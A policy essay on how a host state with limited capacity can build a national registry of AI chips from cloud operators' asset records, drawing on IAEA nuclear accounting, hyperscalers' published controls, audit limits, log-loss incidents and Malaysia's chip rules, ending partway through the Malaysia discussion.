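# Building a national compute registry on cloud operators' own records where the regulator is weaker than the operator

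## What a compute registry is and why a weak regulator would lean on operators

A compute registry is a state's official record of how many AI chips are on its territory, what types they are, where they are, and who owns, operates and uses them. AI chips are specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use to train and run large AI models. They are easier for a government to look for than software or research because they are expensive and frontier AI work takes thousands of them. Most are in data centers. The host state is the country where a data center is located. The operator is the company that runs the hardware day to day, and it may own neither the building nor the chips.

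The idea of a compute registry is only a few years old. In an early version, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that manufacturers put a unique identifier on each chip and that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) extends the record from fabrication to destruction, and notes that fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. A state that controls those plants can start the record there, but a typical host state first encounters the chips at a port or after someone has installed them in a rack. It can do something closer to the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), under which owners or data center operators register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry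 at each sale. The same paper rates this as highly feasible within a year, which seems fair for setting up the reporting, but checking whether the reports are true is harder.

### What goes into the registry, and what it is for

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording serial numbers, ownership history, place of use, declared purpose and transfers. A national registry can start with slightly less, but probably not with less than this:

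| Field | What the state enters | Why it needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Manufacturer and model | Turns a count into an amount of computing power; shows which export rules apply |
| Serial number | The manufacturer's identifier | Tells one chip from another of the same model |
| Site | Building and hall | Tells an inspector where to look |
| Owner | The company that holds title | Identifies who may sell or move the chip |
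| Operator | The company that runs the hardware | Identifies who keeps the records and can open the door |
| Main user | The customer with the largest share of the computing time | Identifies who benefits from the chip |
| Arrival and removal | Two dates | Lets the state work out how many chips should be present on any day |

A compute registry should list the site, operator and user in separate columns. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relayed a New York Times report that a firm named Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at a YTL data center in Johor on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. An official filling in a single "company" column would have written YTL or Speedmatrix and left out Alibaba, the name an export control officer would most want to see.

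States want such a record partly to detect diversion, in which chips reach a place or person the exporting country did not approve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes unique chip identifiers and a registry mainly for this purpose. Host states have a direct interest too, since suppliers can cut off their chip supply. The United States cited diversion risk when it extended chip licensing to Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A registry also supports domestic rules. To license very large training runs, or to question the people behind one, a government needs a list of the sites where such a run could happen and of the customers who use them.

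The remaining purpose is to supply states' declarations about their chips to an international verifier, which would check them. No such body exists yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would need one. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

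For all of these purposes, covering most of the hardware matters more than keeping polished records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a developer who spreads a training run over many small sites loses efficiency and so needs more chips in total, which makes the run hard to hide from a registry that covers most of the hardware. But it also argues that newer training methods can combine chips of different ages, so someone could add old, unregistered chips to a registered stock and pass a legal threshold without the regulator noticing. A registry that records only new arrivals would miss those old chips, so the state has to begin with an inventory of the chips already in the country.

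### The nuclear accounting chain

Proposals for chip registries often borrow from nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The comparison is useful here on one narrow point, because nuclear negotiators had to settle in treaty language how far an inspector may rely on records that somebody else keeps.

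States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign agreements modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. Under these agreements, three parties handle the accounting in turn.

Nuclear material accounting starts with the facility operator's records. The state and the IAEA agree to treat the plant as one or more "material balance areas", each with a boundary that lets staff determine what crosses it and what is inside. For each area, the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, along with the operating data behind the figures, and takes a physical inventory from time to time. The operator must keep these records for at least five years. Movements within an area need not be reported to the agency, so the choice of boundaries affects how much the agency learns. For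 example, moving a server between two halls of a data center campus would generate a report if each hall were its own area, but not if the whole campus were one area.

The state system of accounting and control comes next. It consists of the national authority and the rules that turn operators' records into official reports. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) recommends that this system be independent of operators and of anyone who promotes nuclear energy. For states with a significant nuclear industry, it suggests one section to handle the data and another to inspect. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says the authority should evaluate whether operators' information is correct and complete before passing it on, and that independent auditors should test the operators' records as necessary.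 Reports of inventory changes are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. Material that leaves on March 1 may therefore go unreported until April 30, which would be a long delay for a shipment of servers.

IAEA inspectors then compare the state's reports with the plant's records, measure or count material themselves, and test the measuring instruments, including the operator's. They can also apply seals and use surveillance, and may carry out some of their routine inspections without notice. The IAEA then states, for each area, how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

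Four paragraphs of the IAEA's model text govern how far inspectors may rely on a state's own accounting. Under paragraph 7, the state must run an accounting system and the agency verifies its findings. The agency must take "due account" of the system's technical effectiveness, but its verification has to include its own independent measurements and observations. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to make full use of the state system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Under paragraph 32, that system must include a way to measure quantities, procedures for physical inventories, records and reports for each area, and provisions to ensure that people follow the accounting procedures. Under paragraph 81, in deciding how often and how intensively to inspect, the agency considers how far the state has put paragraph 32 into practice, how promptly it reports, how well its reports match the agency's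 findings, and how far facility operators are functionally independent of the state's accounting system.

A good state system of accounting for nuclear material can justify lighter inspection, but not an exemption from it. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from about 1975, states that the agency alone is responsible for detecting diversion and that nobody can transfer this responsibility.

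The article also distinguishes two levels of assurance within a state. At level I, the state checks that operators are able to account for their material. At level II, it continuously verifies that the accounting has been effective. Most state systems of the time stopped at level I. Where a state reached level II, the agency's governing board accepted coarser detection targets, and inspectors could verify the physical inventory less often than the state did. The agency could increase its own effort where a state fell short.

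This distinction applies to data centers almost unchanged. A hyperscaler, one of the few cloud companies that run data centers worldwide, would easily pass a level I check, since nobody seriously doubts that Microsoft or Amazon can keep track of its machines. Whether the company has told the host state about all of them is a level II question.

### Books, counts and the difference between them

The nuclear accounting terms also carry over, and chips make them simpler. The book inventory is the number of chips that should be present according to the records of arrivals and removals. The physical inventory is the number that people find by counting. The gap between them is the number of unaccounted-for chips:

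book inventory = last physical inventory + arrivals − removals

unaccounted-for chips = book inventory − physical inventory

The example campus, an invented site, held 19,200 AI chips at its last count, in 2,400 servers of eight chips each. Since then, 150 servers (1,200 chips) have arrived and 50 (400 chips) have left, so the book inventory is now 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers. If a new count finds 19,976 chips, then 24 chips, or three servers, are unaccounted for.

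In a plant that handles uranium powder, a gap of that proportion might be only measurement error. Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies in a reactor, and for facilities of that kind the IAEA's handbook gives zero as the normal result. Any other figure needs an explanation, though it may well be routine, such as a technician sending three servers for repair and nobody closing the ticket. The handbook treats unaccounted-for material as an estimate of what might have been available for diversion, not as a sign that diversion took place.

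The figure can also be negative, if the count exceeds the number of chips in the books. This matters to a regulator at least as much as a shortfall, because it suggests that chips arrived without being recorded. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If three servers have vanished and three unrecorded ones have appeared, the totals match, and only a comparison by serial number would show the problem. This is the main reason to keep serial numbers in the records.

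Nuclear inspectors judge how large a gap should worry the state by the amount of material needed for a bomb, which the 1975 article put at up to 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. There is no agreed equivalent for chips, and the nearest figures in the literature differ widely. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to hold more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering data centers that draw more than one megawatt, which it equates with about 1,000 H100s. Neither figure is a limit on losses, but if the example campus held H100s, the first would be 0.08% of its stock, or two servers in 2,500, and the second would be 5%. A fairly rough check would be enough to detect a 5% loss, but detecting a 0.08% loss would be much harder.

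The handbook compares nuclear material with money in a bank, where accounts reveal a loss regardless of who caused it or how, provided that nobody has tampered with the accounts. All of the arithmetic above depends on the same condition. Suppose that 100 more servers, holding 800 chips, arrived at the example campus and the operator left them out of its report to the state. The book inventory would still be 20,000. If the operator's own staff did the counting and skipped those racks, the physical inventory would match, and the official number of unaccounted-for chips would be zero even though 800 chips were missing from the registry.

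The IAEA distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if it accurately describes what the state has declared, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. The agency's board affirmed in 1992 that inspectors must verify both, but according to the IAEA's guidance, the ordinary agreements gave them only limited tools for verifying completeness. In 1997 the board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. A chip registry faces the same difficulty, and operator records are much better evidence of correctness than of completeness.

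### When the middle layer is weak

In nuclear inspections, the state stands between the operator and the inspector. For AI chips, the state is often poorly equipped for that role. It may lack staff who can tell one accelerator from another, software that can take in a list of 20,000 serial numbers, or any legal right to enter the building. Malaysia has a large data center industry but was still considering a law to monitor the sites and their use of chips in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The capability gap is the difference between what the operator and the regulator can each measure, understand and enforce.

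A weak state system is tolerable in the nuclear case because the IAEA can inspect more if the state's work is poor. No comparable body currently backs up a host state's chip registry. The exporting country may make inquiries, but it has its own interests and no general right to inspect. So the state least able to verify would have to do it alone, and the obvious step is to ask the operator for its records.

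There is a reasonable case for relying on operators' records, which already exist. An operator keeps an asset inventory, a database of each piece of hardware with its identity, location, owner and status, because it needs one to repair machines, serve customers and value its property. Mistakes in the inventory cost the operator money, so it has its own reasons to keep the data accurate. A host state starting from nothing would take years to build anything as detailed, and would annoy operators by asking for the same data in a second format. Nuclear practice supports this approach up to a point. It also begins with the operator's books, and under the 1975 article a state with private nuclear companies may delegate accounting and control measures to them, but the body that checks compliance is governmental.

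For some host states, the alternative to using the operator's records is no registry at all. In those states, even a list copied from the operator is an improvement, provided that everyone knows it is only a copy.

The objection to relying on operators' records is that the party under scrutiny supplies the evidence. This can go wrong in two ways. The operator's internal records may be mistaken, or the version that reaches the state may differ from them. The operator's commercial incentive to keep accurate records helps with the first problem but not the second. A company that rents chips to a customer it should not serve will still want accurate records for billing, but it won't want to share them with the state.

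Honest operators pose a milder version of the problem. They may not know who owns the chips they look after or who is behind the customer that signed the contract. They will also use their own definitions. If an operator's database counts a server as "removed" only when the finance department has written it off, the book inventory will include machines that left the country months ago.

A registry with these faults can be worse than having no registry. Once the figures carry a government stamp, an exporting country or a future verifier may treat them as the state's own findings, even though the state has not verified them. On balance, the argument for starting with operators' records looks strong, but the records do not seem to be enough on their own. The registry also needs an independent check that tests them against evidence the operator does not control.

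### Three degrees of reliance

A registry can rely on operators' records to very different degrees. At the highest degree, the operator's data is the registry. The state stores the file it receives, and the official number of chips at the example campus is 20,000 because the file has 20,000 lines. This may be good enough for broad statistics, and it might even expose a theft by an outsider if the operator chooses to report it. But it is close to useless against diversion in which the operator takes part.

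A more cautious state treats the operator's data as a first draft. Officials copy the file into their own database on a fixed date, mark each entry as declared, checked or disputed, and change entries when they find something different. This is the nearest equivalent to the nuclear chain. It needs far less capacity than building a registry from scratch, but it does need some, because if officials never correct the data, the registry is still just the operator's records.

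At the lowest degree of reliance, the operator's data is one source among several. Scher and colleagues plan to locate chips by combining mandatory reporting with supply chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence work, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. A false report would then have to agree with a good deal of other evidence. But their scheme draws on the intelligence services of a coalition led by two superpowers, while the host states considered here are assumed to be short of capacity. Such a state could probably manage a few of the outside sources but not all of them.

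How a country handles conflicting figures shows which arrangement it has more reliably than the legal text does. An operator might report 20,000 chips when an inspector counts 19,976. If an official can enter the lower figure and require the operator to explain the difference, the operator's data is at most a starting point. If the entry stays at 20,000 until the operator agrees to amend it, the operator's data is in practice the registry.

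A regulator may also rely on the operator more for some registry fields than for others. An inspector with access to the hall can read chip types and serial numbers from the hardware, and the owner's name should appear on an invoice. But information about the main user is almost entirely in the operator's customer accounts, and in an arrangement like the one reported from Johor, it may be held by a different company from the one that runs the building. A host state could therefore have a well-tested count of the chips on its territory but little more than the operator's word for who uses them.

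## What Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle record, and what their records miss

The large cloud companies publish descriptions of how they keep their asset inventories, but not the inventories themselves. They write these descriptions mainly for business customers who want to know that their data is safe, so they cover locks and the destruction of disks in detail and barely mention AI chips. The descriptions also set out what staff are supposed to do, which is weaker evidence than the database itself. Still, a host state can use them to work out which records it should be able to ask for.

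### One server, from delivery to destruction

Suppose one of the 150 new servers arrives at the example campus. If Microsoft ran the site, the delivery would normally be scheduled and already have a ticket. According to Microsoft, its asset management team checks the item against the ticket and scans it into the asset management tool. Staff also sign for each new asset, give it a unique tag and check it in to the inventory control system. A ticketing tool and shipping logs track everything the site receives or sends out. One arrival should therefore leave at least a ticket, a scan, a signature and a line in the shipping log. An official could take the arrival date from any of these, and any discrepancy between them would be worth asking about.

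Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives a shorter account. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, staff scan assets after procurement, and a central inventory system records each asset's owner, location, status and maintenance, along with "descriptive information". AWS does not specify whether that includes a serial number, though it very likely does.

Oracle publishes more detail about what it records on its hardware, but less about how it does so. Its *Information and Assets Classification* lists the fields each line of business must record: manufacturer, model, serial number, data center, location within the building, software and owner. These nearly match the first four rows of the registry. But Oracle does not describe how staff receive, scan or tag a server. In its answers to a standard industry questionnaire on cloud security, it adds only that it enters assets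 in an approved register when it buys or creates them, and that its cloud services log changes of location from acquisition to disposal.

A chip registry needs to list individual chips, which these inventories may not do. Microsoft defines the assets in its data centers as servers and network devices, so a server with eight AI chips is one asset with one tag. Oracle's policy calls for the serial number of the "equipment, system or device", which could also mean the server. Both companies may well hold chip serial numbers elsewhere, perhaps in a supplier's shipping data. Software can also read them from the hardware, and some chips can prove their identity through attestation, a signed electronic statement from the device. A state that multiplies the number of servers by eight will get the right total if every server holds eight chips, but it will not be able to compare chips by serial number.

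The word "owner" can also mislead. At Microsoft, every asset has a designated owner who must keep its information up to date, assign it a security classification and authorize its removal. This owner seems to be a team or a manager, not the holder of legal title. Oracle records ownership "at the organizational level", which could mean either. An official who copied the owner column into the registry might enter an engineering department where the registry needs a company.

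Once the server is running, repairs are the most likely source of error. Suppose one of its chips fails and a technician replaces it with a spare. Microsoft has a site services team for such work, and AWS monitors assets under maintenance for ownership, status and resolution. Either company's inventory would still correctly show one server in the same rack with the same tag. But the state's list would now be wrong, because it would give the serial number of the failed chip, which would be awaiting return to the manufacturer. If technicians replaced 2% of the example campus's 20,000 chips in a year (an invented rate), 400 serial numbers would be out of date, although the total would be unchanged. Someone who wanted to swap 24 good chips for 24 broken ones could easily hide the swap among the 400 mismatches left by repairs.

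When hardware moves between sites, the best evidence is a pair of records, one from each end. Microsoft has such records for storage media. Staff seal and lock the container, and the receiving site takes an inventory and confirms receipt. A registry would ideally have the same for AI servers, though if the receiving site is abroad, the host state may see only the sender's record. Asked in the industry questionnaire whether a transfer requires written or cryptographically verifiable authorization, Oracle replies that its services log changes of location, but doesn't say whether anyone has to approve the move first.

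The strictest controls on removal also apply to storage media. AWS keeps devices that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. Microsoft requires two data center staff to supervise media that leave the secure area. These rules protect data, and an AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the companies have less reason to guard retired chips as closely. Retired hardware is also not always destroyed. Microsoft's Circular Centers repurpose decommissioned servers, and the company expected them to raise the reuse of servers and components by up to 90% by 2025. An official who sees chips recorded as "decommissioned" should therefore ask where they went.

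### Telemetry and access logs

Telemetry means measurements that machines report automatically. Nvidia's management software can read a chip's serial number, temperature, power draw and load, and meters measure a building's electricity and cooling.

The three companies publish very little about either. AWS monitors its electrical and mechanical equipment continuously and reviews infrastructure usage and demand at least monthly to plan capacity. Microsoft mentions "automated monitoring tools" that help it track physical and virtual assets. Oracle's *Physical and Environmental Security* requires the companies that supply its data center space to monitor air temperature and humidity. None of these accounts covers which chip measurements the company takes, how often it takes them or how long it keeps them. A host state needs those details before it can plan around the data. An inspector who visits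 once a year could get far more use from hourly totals kept for five years than from readings taken every few seconds but deleted after a week.

Even good telemetry covers only running hardware, so it misses chips in powered-down servers or on the spares shelf. Some customers rent a whole physical machine and install their own operating system. The operator may then have to rely on power meters and the server's separate management controller, which provide less information about individual chips.

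The companies disclose more about how they track who enters the building. At Microsoft's data centers, people request temporary access through a ticketing system and need a badge and a biometric check to move through the building. The system logs each entry and exit, and managers review the access list every quarter. Cameras watch the front and back of every rack and the shipping and receiving areas. AWS also logs physical access, requires people to badge in and out of server rooms, and records the access points on camera.

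The main weakness of these records for a registry is how briefly they are kept. Microsoft keeps video for at least 90 days. Oracle keeps video and access control logs for 30 to 90 days, depending on the site. AWS keeps images "according to legal and compliance requirements", without giving a number. Suppose an annual count at the example campus finds three servers missing. With 90-day retention, the video would cover only the last quarter of the year. At an Oracle site with 30-day retention, the video and access control logs would cover only the last month. If the servers were removed before then, these records would not show who took them. The host state can require longer retention, since Microsoft and Oracle both make retention subject to local law.

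Administrator logs are a separate kind of access log that records which employee signed in to which system and what that person did there. According to Oracle's *System and Organization Controls (SOC 3) Report* (2024), customers of some of its database machines can grant and revoke Oracle's access and get near real-time reports on what its staff did, so showing such logs to an outsider is at least feasible. The logins that matter most to a registry are those to the inventory itself, because anyone who can change a server's status to "removed" can take eight chips out of the record without touching the hardware.

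### Which record could fill which field

The table sets the fields of the registry beside the operator's records.

| Registry field | Record that could fill it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Manufacturer and model in the asset inventory | The entry may describe the server and not the chips inside it |
| Serial number | Asset inventory, supplier's shipping list, or a software query | May be the server's number; **spare parts** may have no entry, and repairs change the chips |
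| Site | Location field in the asset inventory | **Chips away for repair** may keep their old location |
| Owner | Purchase invoice | **Chips owned by tenants** may be missing from the operator's inventory altogether |
| Operator | Maintenance contract and lease | In **leased halls**, one company runs the hardware and another runs the building |
| Main user | Billing and usage records | Shows the account holder, not the **final customer behind a reseller** |
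| Arrival and removal | Delivery ticket, shipping log, disposal record | "Removed" may mean out of the rack, out for repair, or written off |

Most of these gaps come from how the cloud business works, and perfect records would not close them. AWS says its inventory covers "AWS-owned assets", which is reasonable for AWS, but many data centers also house tenants' machines. A landlord who rents out floor space and electricity may know how much power a tenant's cage draws but not what is in it. The state would then have to get the inventory from the tenant, which it can do only if it knows the tenant exists.

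Leased space also splits the records for a single machine between two companies. Oracle places some of its database hardware inside Microsoft's data centers for a service called Oracle Database@Azure. Oracle runs the infrastructure, and Microsoft is responsible for the physical data center. Oracle's inventory would therefore include a machine's serial number, while Microsoft would hold the badge log for the room, so an inspector would need records from both. These machines run databases, but two companies could use the same arrangement for AI chips.

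In other cases the customer provides the building. Under Oracle's *Security Responsibilities* for a product called Compute Cloud@Customer, Oracle installs and maintains the rack, while the customer guards it and keeps spare parts in a locked cabinet. If the rack held AI chips, the spares would be on the premises of a company that might not think of itself as part of the cloud industry. Oracle also builds entire cloud regions in customers' data centers, and its 2024 report lists some in Muscat, Doha and Gazipur, Bangladesh, among other places.

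The final customer is harder still to identify when a reseller is involved. Oracle's Alloy program lets partners become cloud providers with their own branding and customers. In 2024 Oracle had Alloy regions in Rome, Tokyo and Auckland. The partner manages the business side, so a host state that wants the final customer's name would probably have to ask the partner. The Johor case seems to have been similar, with Speedmatrix as the intermediary. A registry that takes its "main user" from the hyperscaler's billing system will often list an intermediary instead of the final customer.

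Spares and repairs are easier to deal with. If the registry treats the spares shelf and the repair shop as locations, it can still record where a chip is after it leaves its server. This requires records for individual chips, though, which the operator may not keep.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test

An operator that does not want inspectors in its data halls will probably point out that outside auditors already visit, usually offering a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect its systems. The more thorough version tests whether the controls worked throughout a period of months. SOC 3 is a shorter version for the public. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate means an auditor found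 that the company's management system met it.

External auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements over a year, according to AWS's *Data Layer*. Depending on the program, they may interview employees about how they dispose of storage media, watch camera feeds, observe entrances and examine access control devices. AWS publishes each SOC report about six weeks after the end of the 12-month period it covers.

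But an audit of controls tests whether the operator follows its procedures, not how many chips it has. Suppose an auditor at the example campus takes the list of 150 servers delivered since the last count, picks 25, and checks that each has a ticket, a scan and a signature. If all 25 do, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the receiving procedure works. If the operator had left another 100 servers off the list, as in the earlier example, the result would have been the same, because none of them could have been in the sample. A careful auditor also tests whether the list is complete, but mostly by comparing it with the operator's other records. No one in this process counts the 20,000 chips or checks whether the state knows about them.

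The company also defines what the audit covers. In Oracle's SOC 3 report for April to September 2024, management takes responsibility for describing the system's boundaries. It lists more than 100 services and the cities that host them, and asserts that Oracle's controls gave "reasonable assurance" of meeting its commitments on security, availability and confidentiality. Management does not assert how many machines each city has. The report also excludes Microsoft's controls over the halls that house Oracle's hardware, and assumes that they work.

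Where Oracle rents space from a supplier, it reviews the supplier's SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports, and visits the site if there are none. This is reasonable for Oracle, but a registry's assurance about a leased hall may then rest on one company's reading of a report about another company's controls. A state relying on the reports customers get might not learn which buildings they cover, since AWS keeps the locations of its data centers confidential and does not allow customer tours.

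The reports can still save a regulator some work. If an auditor has found that an operator reliably follows its receiving and disposal procedures, an inspector can spend less time on paperwork and more on the racks, though the finding calls for some caution because the operator pays the auditor. A poor audit result would be more informative than a good one, because an operator that cannot follow its own receiving procedure is unlikely to have an accurate inventory.

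### When the logs were missing

There is no good public evidence on how often a hyperscaler's chip inventory is wrong. The best-documented failures involve security logs, a different kind of record, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate of a chip count. They do show how a very capable company can lack a record it badly needs, and what happens to governments that depend on the company.

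In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, broke into the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The group had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but nine months after discovering the intrusion it still did not know, and it had no logs that could show how it happened.

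Some of the records had expired, because the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. Microsoft gave May 15 as the start of the intrusion, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier.

Microsoft had never collected some of the other records. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of access to mailboxes. The Commerce Department did not have that license. Microsoft switched on the extra logging after the attack but could not supply the earlier data. It first told Commerce that the intruders had got in on June 21, but logs it provided later moved the date back to June 6. The British victims also lacked the enhanced logs, and the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Britain's cyber agency was in the position of a weak regulator, although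 it is far better equipped than most host states' data center regulators will be.

Microsoft's public explanation was also wrong for months. On September 6, 2023, it wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards it realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material", and the Board disagreed.

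The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their key-management systems and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It also asked them to give customers basic access logs at no extra charge and to keep these for at least six months by default. Microsoft had already begun to offer more security logs for free in 2023, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. In its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), Microsoft announced a two-year retention period for audit logs from its identity systems, and central log collection on more than 99% of its network devices.

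Microsoft lost more logs that same month. Business Insider reported that a bug in one of the company's internal monitoring agents disrupted the upload of log data to its central platform from September 2 to September 19, 2024. Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5 and tried to keep the data flowing by periodically restarting the agents or servers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft confirms partial loss of security log data on multiple platforms* (2024) reported that the loss was partial but affected major security products, including Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, which companies use to detect attacks. Microsoft fixed the bug by rolling back a service change. It said it had informed all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive quoted a security researcher who knew of two that had lost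 data and had not been told.

The 2024 case is instructive for a registry because customers' services kept running throughout. In a similar failure at the example campus, 2,500 servers would be working normally while their records had gaps. If the operator sent the state a daily file of the chips that had reported in, several thousand chips could seem to have suddenly disappeared. If the software instead filled each gap with the last known value, the file would look perfect but would hide the departure of any chips during those two weeks. The state therefore needs to know which entries are fresh readings and which are copies of old ones.

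### What an operator can see of its customers' work

An operator with complete logs of its own systems would still know rather little about what its customers do with the chips. Microsoft faced this problem on August 6, 2025, when The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit such use, and on August 15 it announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

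The reviewers worked from Microsoft's business data. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, mentioned financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that neither the company nor its outside advisers accessed the Israeli defense ministry's content, out of respect for customer privacy.

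This was enough for Microsoft to act on. The review found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and on September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's services. But Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The company's records covered who the customer was, what it consumed and where, while the allegation about what the stored data contained came from outside. Microsoft has since begun to revise how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and has added a way for employees to report concerns. None of the follow-up steps it has described involves looking at customers' content.

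Microsoft's restraint came from policy and contract, while Amazon has built a similar limit into its hardware. AWS says the Nitro System, the platform beneath its computing rental service EC2, has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to EC2 servers, read the memory of customers' instances, or access data on their encrypted volumes. Oracle also designs its cloud to keep its staff out of customers' servers and storage once those are set up. Banks, hospitals and governments want this protection, and the host state may well be a customer itself, so demanding that operators remove it for a registry would be a mistake.

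For most registry fields, an operator doesn't need to inspect what its customers are running. It can count its chips without reading what is in their memory, and it has to meter each customer's use to send a bill. Some proposals would require more than this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for example, proposes recording a declared purpose for each chip. The operator could pass on whatever the customer declared, but it would often have no way to check it.

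Suppose one account rented 8,000 chips at the example campus for 30 days. The operator could report with some confidence that the account had rented 5.76 million chip-hours, or 40% of the site's capacity for the month, which would make the account holder a strong candidate for "main user". The operator might have to guess whether the chips trained an AI model or simulated the weather. If the account belonged to a reseller, the operator might not know whose work it was either.

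## Deciding which tasks the state cannot leave to the operator

A host state that builds its registry on operators' records can leave much of the daily work to the companies. How much depends on the gap in capability between the regulator and the operator, and the term "weak regulator" is too vague to plan around. A ministry may have good engineers but no right to enter a building, or broad police powers but no staff who can read the records. Five questions distinguish these cases: can the regulator read the operator's records, reproduce a total from them, identify the hardware, enter a site without the operator's consent, and impose a penalty?

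### Five questions, tried out in practice

Most agencies will say yes if someone simply asks them, so officials should have to try each task.

The state can test whether an official can read an operator's records by giving the official a real file from the operator's asset inventory and asking what it contains. The example campus's file might have 2,500 lines, each representing a server with eight chips. An official who counts each line as one chip will leave 17,500 chips out of the registry.

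Having an official reproduce a total shows whether they depend on the operator's arithmetic. From the last count and the arrivals and removals since, the official should get 20,000 chips for the example campus. Suppose the operator's own total is 20,160, because its finance department has not yet written off 20 of the 50 servers that left. An official who can't rebuild the total will copy 20,160 into the registry and won't know to ask about the extra 160 chips.

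To identify the chips, the official stands in front of a rack and names the chip model, the number of chips and their serial numbers. The operator's technician should not help, because an official who writes down what the technician reads out is only collecting the operator's record again.

The right of entry matters most when someone refuses. In a leased hall, an inspector may need rights against the landlord, the company that runs the hardware and the tenant that owns it. A right that takes two weeks of letters to use is of little use, because a few trucks could take 50 servers away in an afternoon.

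A useful test of penalties is the smallest false statement an official could punish. Many states can prosecute smuggling, but a registry more often needs to punish routine violations, such as a late report or a refusal to explain 24 missing chips. If illegal export is the only offense, an operator that misreports its stock risks nothing until somebody proves that chips crossed a border.

The answers determine the remedy. A state that cannot read records, reproduce totals or identify hardware can train or hire people who can, probably within a year. The legal powers to enter sites and punish operators come only from legislation, and neither contractors nor good engineers can substitute for it. A country's wealth is a poor guide to whether it has passed such legislation.

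### Malaysia's rules and the Speedmatrix case

Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It also has enough agencies, and its difficulty in November 2026 was mainly legal.

The country's main chip rule dates from July 14, 2025, when the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US AI chips would need a permit (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The rule rests on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on the official list of strategic items. Section 12 requires at least 30 days' notice from anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods will be misused.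 The announcement therefore seems broader than section 12, and an exporter who suspected nothing might argue that the section did not apply. MITI presented the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

The permit rule covers only American chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. Importing AI chips that would remain in Malaysia still required no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). In book-inventory terms, Malaysia could record removals of American chips but had no opening count and no dedicated record of arrivals.

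Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore-based cloud computing firm Megaspeed, reportedly ran chips in Johor for Alibaba. On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government had no plans to investigate it over allegations that it had channeled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If the firm bought the chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", AsiaOne reported.

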